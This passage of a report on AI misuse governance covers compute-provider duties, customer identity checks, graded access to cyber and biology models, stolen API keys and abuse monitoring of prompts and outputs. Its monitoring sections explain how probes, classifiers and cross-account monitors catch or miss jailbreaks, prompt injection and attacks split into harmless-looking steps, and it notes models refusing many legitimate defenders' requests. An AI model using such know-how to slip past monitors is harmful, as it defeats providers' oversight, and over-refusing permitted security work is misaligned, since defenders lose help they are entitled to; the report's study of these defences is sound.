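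Neither law regulates a cloud company for renting out processors or reselling someone else's model. The laws could cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft only as developers of their own models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

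### Reporting child sexual abuse material

US law is firmest on child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service that learns of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The section covers companies that offer the public storage or processing over a network, which includes cloud companies and probably most model services. The material can include AI-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

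The duty to report begins only when the company has actual knowledge. The American statute expressly does not require companies to search, although Heim and colleagues describe laws of this kind as duties to "detect and report". Many large services choose to scan for known images. A company that rents out processors and never looks at its customers' files will have little to report.

Congress had a constitutional reason for leaving the search voluntary. If the government compelled companies to scan private files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and exclude evidence they gathered without a warrant. A law requiring model services to search prompts for other crimes could raise the same problem. Currently, a provider that discovers a phishing operation may close the account without reporting the operation to anyone.

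### European rules for hosts and model developers

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users and include cloud storage, web hosts and model-hosting sites. A host is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Hosts must offer a way to report illegal content and explain their decisions to the users affected. They must also alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which would cover some weapons work but probably not an ordinary phishing email. Member states cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store.

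These rules suit a website that hosts a fraudster's fake bank page. They fit a chatbot less clearly, because the provider's model generates the text and the user only requests it. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot's answer counts as information the service stores for the user.

The EU AI Act deals with the models, and its term "provider" usually means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk, and their developers must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A separate ban on "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026.

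A cloud company doesn't take on an AI developer's legal duties merely by renting it computers. Those duties may still affect the company indirectly, because developers of the largest models must protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model weights, and a developer that rents its data centre needs the owner's help to do so.

### China's rules for public AI services

China puts much more responsibility on the service provider. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

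Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities and review both what users enter and what the system produces. App stores must check that synthetic media apps have completed the required security assessments and filings.

These duties also serve political censorship. The 2023 measures ban content that undermines state power or national unity, as well as content involving fraud or violence, and they hold the company responsible for what its model generates. An identity check may therefore be as dangerous for someone who asks about a banned political subject as it is for a fraudster. Democracies could adopt the reporting duty without the speech rules, but they would still have to decide which offences justify sending a private conversation to the police.

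### The argument for mandatory duties on compute providers

Heim and colleagues want the law to require the record keeping, verification and enforcement that they assign to compute providers. They would go beyond Executive Order 14110 by covering American customers as well as foreign ones, but only customers who use as much computing power as the most advanced models require.

Heim and colleagues first argue that self-reporting is weak. Governments have started to regulate advanced AI, but they depend largely on developers to say what they are training, and developers have reasons to leave things out. A cloud company's billing records could provide a second account. The main objection is privacy, because an official who knows how many chips a company is using, and for how long, could guess when its next model is due without reading any code. Heim and colleagues would limit the records to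 high-level information. Privacy is thus a weak objection to recording the chip-hours of a few very large customers, but a strong one to inspecting their code and data, which a government would have to do to learn whether a model was for fraud or medicine.

The paper also predicts a small burden, because the duties would apply only to the largest customers and the clouds able to host them. Critics worry about competition, because compliance has fixed costs that Amazon can spread over its huge customer base and a small chip-rental firm can't. Foreign governments might also avoid American clouds that report to the US government, as the paper acknowledges. A high threshold would address most of the worry about small firms, but actual proposals may not have one. The 2024 identification rule would have covered every foreign customer, including those on free trials.

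The scheme can work only if customers cannot escape it by switching providers or countries. Heim and colleagues concede that success "hinges on" adoption by many countries. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can divide the work among several providers or countries. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total nears a legal limit, but the count would not include chip-hours bought elsewhere. The November export rule partly addresses this problem because it applies to American chips in foreign data centres. That works only while customers have no good alternative to those chips, and stricter rules give them more reason to find one.

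The case is least convincing in assuming that a cloud company can check a developer independently. Many leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, which closes a loophole but leaves the company reporting on its own work. A cloud company that has invested in a developer also stands to lose money if it exposes that developer's violation.

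The June episode complicates this objection. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, yet Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A financial stake apparently doesn't always stop a provider from reporting problems. But Amazon also trains models that compete with Anthropic's, so it could have reasons to report too much as well as too little. A law that relied on such companies would need a regulator able to inspect the underlying records.

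## Checking who the customer is

To open a chatbot account, a fraudster usually needs an email address or phone number and, for a paid plan, a working card. None of these reliably shows who is behind the account. Banks address the same problem with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who owns or controls it. AI providers have started to use similar checks, mostly for customers who want more than an ordinary chatbot offers.

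### What providers collect and verify

Anthropic began asking some consumer users for government ID in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. It may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during what its *Identity verification on Claude* calls routine integrity checks. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie, which makes it harder to use a stolen document. Anthropic rejects scans, digital IDs and student cards. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check, which typically takes less than five minutes.

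Passing the check suggests that a real person holds a genuine document. It doesn't show what the person plans to do with Claude, so Anthropic may still ban the account later.

Companies are harder to check because the name on a company register may belong to a lawyer or to another company. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that providers collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. Providers would then trace the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. If a holding company owns 60% of a start-up and one investor owns half of the holding company, that investor indirectly owns 30% of the start-up, so the provider would need the investor's name,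 date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. If five investors each owned 20%, none would count as a beneficial owner unless they exercised substantial control.

The provider would compare these details with government registries, which have gaps. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would help expose shell companies. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted US-formed companies from the rule.

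The provider would report a customer to the government if, for example, the customer appeared on a sanctions list, had unclear funding, had directors with strong ties to a country of concern, or asked for far more computing power than today's leading models need. After approving a customer, the provider would keep watching for orders larger than the stated project needs and for patterns of use that don't match it, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model.

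### The compute threshold

Egan and Heim would reserve these checks for customers who use about as much computing power as a leading model requires. Their example was GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers already bill by the chip-hour (one AI processor used for one hour), so they can estimate a customer's total without looking at any code or data:

total operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

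An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a government set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure in the EU AI Act, a customer would reach it after about 2.8 million chip-hours at that speed. Chips usually run well below their top speed, so the rules would have to specify whether providers count the operations a customer could have performed or estimate how many it actually performed.

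Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If its chips are counted as running at top speed, a customer with 10,000 H100s would trigger the first warning on the sixth day and the second on the tenth, then reach the threshold on the twelfth. The provider would have to cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. The two days after the second warning are not long to trace owners through several countries, but Egan and Heim don't expect providers to depend on the warnings often. Anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first, which gives the provider time to investigate. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start.

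A customer's total computing use could cross the threshold even if the final training run for their model stays below it. Developers make trial runs and repeat work, so the total may be two to four times what the final run used.

The scheme would not cover the phishing fraudster. Egan and Heim acknowledge that smaller models can also help with weapons or hacking, but argue that checking everyone would burden industry and give officials more information than they could handle. They suggest, however, combining the scheme with light checks on all customers under the 2021 executive order on which the proposed US identification rule is based.

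### How the scheme compares with banking

US banks must identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, examine the riskier ones more closely, trace beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim borrow nearly all of these requirements in their proposal for cloud companies. But a cloud company, unlike a bank, has few ways to verify what a customer says it is doing, and some "confidential computing" services technically prevent the company from seeing the customer's data.

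Banks also have more outside help. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists countries with weak controls, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. The computing industry has no equivalent bodies. Egan and Heim want providers to compare records to catch customers who divide a project between clouds, but note that American antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. A technique called private set intersection can help by letting two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

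Checks also need enforcement. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion by customers. Some split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 daily reporting limit, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself.

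American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The scheme for checking computing customers would cost much less if it kept its high threshold.

### Graded access for security work

Identity checks can also determine which version of a model a customer gets. Under graded access, anyone can use the ordinary model with its full safeguards, while vetted users get a stronger model or one that refuses less. This suits cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A criminal and a hired tester may both want code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's server, but only the tester has the hospital's permission. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were often refusing requests from many defenders.

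OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026, using an automated system to verify individuals' identities. In April it added higher tiers, while Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The companies' approaches have since become more alike.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, and suits work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced, often offensive, security work. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2% without them, because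 the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. Most of the additional danger therefore comes with approval for Red, although the test measured how often the models responded, not how much real damage they could help someone do.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations that the work is authorised. Under OpenAI's programme terms, the answers on the application form become part of the customer's contract, so a false answer would give OpenAI grounds to act against a security firm, though this may not deter a criminal group. For GPT-6 Cyber, released in November and rated in OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk, the company chose a smaller group of Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

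Anthropic has offered three tiers of access since October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which requires photo ID and a description of their security work. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted work document from the past year. For Specialized Access, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

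Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Applicants must also attest to their own security, which for the two higher tiers includes background checks on staff.

### Graded access for biology

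Anthropic doesn't relax its biology safeguards for customers approved for security work, and it has a separate life sciences programme. OpenAI has two main routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one for vetted organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models. These organisations must provide additional information about themselves and their projects.

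The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research. At its launch in April 2026, it was available only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. It now has two tiers, Research and Discovery, each with its own models and biological safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Laboratories at American universities can apply for access through a separate plan, which does not include the API.

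| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the external cyber filters |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Specialised models for exploit and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
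| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Mainline models for biological research |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | Specialised life sciences models, in two tiers |

The biology programmes are for institutions, but both companies accept individuals for at least some security work. One likely reason is that independent researchers find many software flaws, while most laboratory biology is done in organisations that already supervise it.

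### Stolen accounts

An identity check verifies who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Programs usually connect to a model service with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as if they were the customer. The provider sees an established account with a genuine owner, so a stricter check at sign-up would not prevent this.

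Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has investigated such attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that they have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Underground markets now trade in credentials for AI models, which let a buyer use a model without showing ID while the victim pays for the usage.

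A victim may learn of the misuse from the bill. A provider could notice sooner if an account that normally makes a few hundred requests a day suddenly made many thousands, but a small amount of misuse on a busy company's account would be much harder to spot.

The restricted programmes include some protection against theft. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys in the Defense tier, and it already requires the higher tiers to turn off API keys and connect in other ways. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to confirm logins with a small device called a hardware security key. Its default network restriction for GPT-6 Cyber should also stop a thief from using a stolen API key elsewhere. Ordinary accounts usually have fewer of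 these protections and depend more on the customer being careful.

### Resellers and front companies

Legitimate resellers, such as model routers, can also hide the user's identity from the developer. When OpenAI expanded its security programme in April, it warned that it might limit the use of its more permissive models on third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

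One solution is to give the reseller's customers the model's results but not direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users can direct a model themselves. A security product can run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch. Under Anthropic's current rules, a member needs separate approval for each service or product it offers clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. According to it-daily's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, OpenAI also lets partners such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its security models into their products, but only the partners have direct access to the models.

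This approach works less well for rented processors, because customers rent them to run whatever they like. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate sublessors, the firms that rent computing power and then lease it to others.

A front company is harder to catch because its paperwork may be genuine. It can have a valid registration, a real director with a passport and a plausible website while working for someone else. Ownership checks will expose a careless front, but not one whose official owners have agreed to hide the real owner. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators carry out their own inquiries and spot checks. That is realistic for the few companies that rent thousands of chips, but less realistic for every small security firm that applies to use a restricted model.

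Anthropic requires a year-old registration and evidence of recent work, which makes a front organization slower and more expensive to set up. This probably deters fraud rings more than it deters intelligence agencies, which can afford to wait and may have the most use for a model that writes exploits. An agency that gets access still has to use the model under monitoring, and a pattern of attacks on systems outside its stated work could reveal it.

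### Privacy, anonymity and small users

According to Gadget Review, Persona collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If this data is stolen, people can't replace their face as they would a password. Anthropic says that Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID images and selfies, that neither company may use them for marketing, and that Anthropic does not train models on them. However, Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic must also respond to valid legal demands.

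Demands for ID matter most to people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A whistleblower might ask a chatbot how to report an employer, or a dissident might ask about a banned political group. An account opened with only an email address gives them some protection, but a passport check ties the account to their legal name. Anthropic's main defence is that it checks only some users, so most people can still avoid showing ID, but Anthropic decides when to ask and could ask more often.

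Small users have different problems. Someone without a physical photo ID can't pass Anthropic's check. An independent security researcher can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled, and a biologist without an institution has no obvious way into OpenAI's programmes. Graded access reaches much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would affect only those with very large computing budgets. Anthropic does accept volunteer maintainers of open-source software for its lowest tier, and rejected applicants can keep using its ordinary models and reapply after seven days.

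The case for checking identity is strong for models that write working exploits. One malicious user could cause serious damage, and without checks a developer would have to refuse legitimate testers or limit access to a few dozen large organisations. The case is much weaker for ordinary chatbots, because universal checks would require ID from an enormous number of harmless users, while a phishing fraudster could still buy a stolen account or run an open-weight model.

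## How a model service detects misuse in prompts and outputs

An identity check usually happens before the customer has done anything wrong. After that, the service can see what the customer does only through the prompts sent to the model and the outputs it returns. Abuse monitoring is the automated and human checking of these prompts and outputs for breaches of the usage policy. Services also run filters that can block a single answer, but monitoring is mainly for finding customers who keep misusing the service.

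### Azure's process, step by step

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs several checks on a request before a customer can lose their account over it. According to Microsoft, classifiers first look for categories of harm in prompts and outputs and assign a severity level to anything they find. These classifiers may well miss a phishing email that reads like a real bank's.

Other software then scores the customer's pattern of use by how often the classifiers have found harmful content, how severe the content was and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, count as a sign of intent.

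Patterns of flags matter because even a good classifier makes many mistakes over time. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and its errors are independent, an innocent customer who sends 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). A service that acted on single flags would soon suspect most of its regular users.

According to an older Microsoft post, the monitoring system analyses each customer's Azure resource, not each end user. A fraudster who uses a company's writing assistant therefore makes the company look suspicious. Microsoft offered a separate tool that ranked an app's users by how abusive they seemed, but it relied on the app maker to send a user identifier with each request.

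When the system flags content or a pattern, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, an AI model does this review. If the case is complicated and the automated result is too uncertain, a Microsoft employee may read the material and confirm or correct the finding. Microsoft says that these reviewers can look up only individual flagged requests, from a secure workstation and after a manager has approved access, and that reviewers for services deployed in the European Economic Area work there.

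If the reviews confirm enough abuse to cross a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and may suspend or end access. Approved customers with confidential data can opt out of human review. Automated review may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. If Microsoft sees signs of severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

### Why most flags are wrong

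Because misuse is rare, a flag is much less reliable than the classifier's accuracy suggests. A service might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

The calculation is simple in terms of odds. Before any check, the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by the catch rate divided by the false positive rate:

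odds after a flag = odds before × (0.95 ÷ 0.01)

The resulting odds are about 1 to 105. A second check of the same quality multiplies them by 95 again if its errors are independent of the first check's.

| Flagged by | Malicious accounts | Harmless accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three independent checks | 86 | 1 | 99% |

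A provider that automatically banned every account flagged by the first check would remove about 105 harmless customers for each malicious one. Even after the second check, slightly more than half of its bans would be mistakes. Automatic responses at these stages should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, such as a delay or a warning. Stronger automatic action is easier to justify when false positives are extremely rare, as when an uploaded image matches the digital fingerprint of known child sexual abuse material.

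The second check also makes human review practical. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each account, the first check alone creates about 2,500 hours of work, or a 40-hour week for 63 people. The second check reduces this to about 48 hours, but the provider then misses ten malicious accounts instead of five.

This reduction in false flags largely disappears if the two checks make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly flags the same harmless accounts as the first, all 9,999 false flags remain. If it wrongly confirms 30% of them, about 3,000 harmless accounts remain flagged alongside 90 malicious ones, and 97% of the flags are wrong.

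Two AI models that read the same prompts probably make some of the same mistakes, because the same text can mislead both. For example, both would classify a hired tester's request for exploit code as dangerous. A human reviewer who sees only the code may make the same mistake. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a signed testing agreement, is more useful here than another reading of the prompts.

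### Who does the looking

Microsoft does all the monitoring for models it sells directly on Azure, and OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts or outputs. Other cloud marketplaces divide this monitoring differently, and some have changed their approach this year.

In April 2026, AWS described the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs, though it might send developers anonymised statistics from its classifiers. But by November, AWS was keeping flagged traffic from OpenAI's proprietary models for a further automated check. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it was keeping all traffic by default, and AWS staff were allowed to review what the classifiers flagged.

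Google has three levels of monitoring, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts if a classifier detects something suspicious. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity restrictions, it may log prompts and responses even if nothing has been flagged. At the strictest level, which covers Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and recent OpenAI models, Google logs every prompt and response, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs.

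Google employees don't normally read flagged prompts to Google's own models from customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that replaces the online terms. A thief using an API key stolen from one of these customers would therefore face less human scrutiny than someone who had signed up online.

OpenAI monitors its API and sorts requests by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes human review and warnings before the company suspends an individual end user. If a customer's requests don't include safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

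OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating its cybersecurity checks, which may flag legitimate defensive work. It sometimes holds back an answer while it runs an extra automated check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules. This policy is sensible because many flags are likely to be wrong.

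| Service and models | Who runs the automated checks | Who may read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has opted out |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's safety staff |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | AWS | No routine human review described |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS | AWS staff |
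| Google Cloud, Google's own models | Google | Google staff, except for master agreement customers |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and recent OpenAI models | Google and the developer | Google staff |
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, with exceptions for approved customers |

### What an account's score should count

Counting harmful requests may fail to identify the most dangerous customers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised what each account had done, matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

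The score is the sum of the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. With addition, an account that has used Claude to write working malware still gets a significant score even if nobody has found a victim.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk (0.27). The median account used 16 techniques. An espionage operation with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30, while several low-risk accounts used more. The operation stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let it carry out successive stages of an attack without human help.

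Lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the network, was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of the difference may exist because the scoring method gives such techniques a high weight. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and other detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores. But the data come only from accounts that Anthropic caught, so they can't show which signs would expose the ones it missed.

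### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads text often requires a second language model, which costs money and slows down the service. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little cost, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a harm score:

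harm score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so a command's score can depend on what came before it. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Because they labelled each passage separately, the probe could learn to raise its score for a harmful request and lower it again if the model refused.

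The researchers set the alert threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of challenging harmless conversations. On new test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response.

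These are strong results, but AI models produced the labels, so the probe may have learned some of their mistakes. The false positive rate would also be too high for automatic bans. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless accounts in the million-account example, that would be about 50,000 accounts. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers calibrated the probe on difficult cases and most traffic is easier to judge.

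Probes can also fail on material unlike their training data. Google's researchers used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and found that those trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. An agent that works for hours can easily produce a very long input.

Developers often use a probe on the model's internal computations as a first check that takes little compute, then have a language model review what it flags. The two may share fewer mistakes than a pair of text classifiers would, because they work from different information, though similar training labels could still cause both to make the same mistakes. Only a company with access to the internal computations can use a probe, so an app maker that buys access to the model through an API has to rely on the text.

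### Misuse that no single request reveals

A login page, a password-reset email and a script for sending messages are all ordinary things to ask for, but together they make up much of a phishing kit. A monitor that examines each request separately may not flag any of them.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a user pursued a harmful goal through harmless-looking steps. In others, the harmful instruction came from outside the conversation, for example in an email that the agent read (prompt injection). The researchers allowed at most 10% false positives. They counted a flag as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it achieved the overall goal.

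In the main tests, most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the step-by-step attacks. But even at their best settings, their first flag was timely in only 14% to 50% of cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. The monitor's instructions also mattered. A monitor that judged the overall intent of the conversation did little better than chance on prompt injection, while one that saw the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action was nearly perfect.

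With most of the monitor models tested, the action-based set-ups also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these as errors because no harm followed. A provider might reasonably disagree, since a customer who keeps making harmful requests is worth investigating even if the model keeps refusing. Azure counts repeated jailbreak attempts for much the same reason. A single AI model wrote all the agents' responses, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how they would perform on real traffic.

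Other systems follow one user across separate conversations. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components of each kind of harm. After each conversation, the system adds any components the user has obtained to a running inventory. If the list for phishing had five components and the provider set the threshold at 60%, the system would flag a user who had obtained any three, however long that took.

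Because nothing leaves the inventory, months of harmless use cannot hide the evidence. Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks to compare the inventory with a method that compresses a user's history into a short summary. The summary method became worse at telling attackers from other users when harmless sessions diluted the signs of an attack.

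Because the inventory is permanent, a web developer who builds a login page in spring and an email system in autumn might eventually collect the same components as a fraudster. The test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases, so it can't show how often this would happen on a service where almost all users are harmless.

An attacker may also divide the work among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an ordinary monitor first gave each request a suspicion score. The system then converted the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and placed it in the group of earlier requests it most resembled. To save time, the system compared it with each group's average rather than with every past request. If a group gathered enough suspicious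 requests from different accounts, a language model read the most suspicious ones together and decided whether they were part of one attack.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations, which outnumbered the harmful ones by up to 100 to 1. Their system detected attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. During two months of testing by people trying to defeat it, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts on different accounts.

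The system's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. This is a serious limitation because a real service may have far more harmless traffic than the experiment did. In the million-account example, harmless accounts outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

### Analysing traffic in aggregate

Grouping similar conversations can also help a provider's staff spot misuse without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has an AI model summarise each conversation and leave out personal details. It then groups similar summaries and describes each group. For example, analysts can see that many accounts are asking for nearly identical bank emails, and investigate. Brown and colleagues consider it too slow and expensive to periodically regroup all past conversations for live monitoring, so this method is better suited to finding trends and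 directing investigations.

Google uses a simpler technique on traffic to its less restricted Gemini model. Its automated system creates what Google Cloud calls "anonymized shingles" and analyses usage patterns. In computing, shingles are short, overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find near-copies.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing for customers with confidential data. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. If it detects a risk, staff see only the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, perhaps to appeal or explain a security test.

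This protects a hospital's records, for example, much better than ordinary human review does. But OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether an alert is wrong, so the customer has to notice the error and provide the evidence. An honest customer has good reason to do that, but a malicious one can keep the content private and leave OpenAI to decide from the alert alone.

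## How much customer content providers may keep

A monitor that connects requests across days or accounts needs a record of earlier traffic. Many hospitals, banks and law firms want their AI provider to keep no such record, because they owe patients and clients confidentiality, and hackers can steal stored text or a court can demand it. OpenAI and Anthropic used to let approved business customers opt out of storage. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models. Both companies have since introduced systems in which software checks stored conversations but their staff don't read them.

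### What each setting leaves behind

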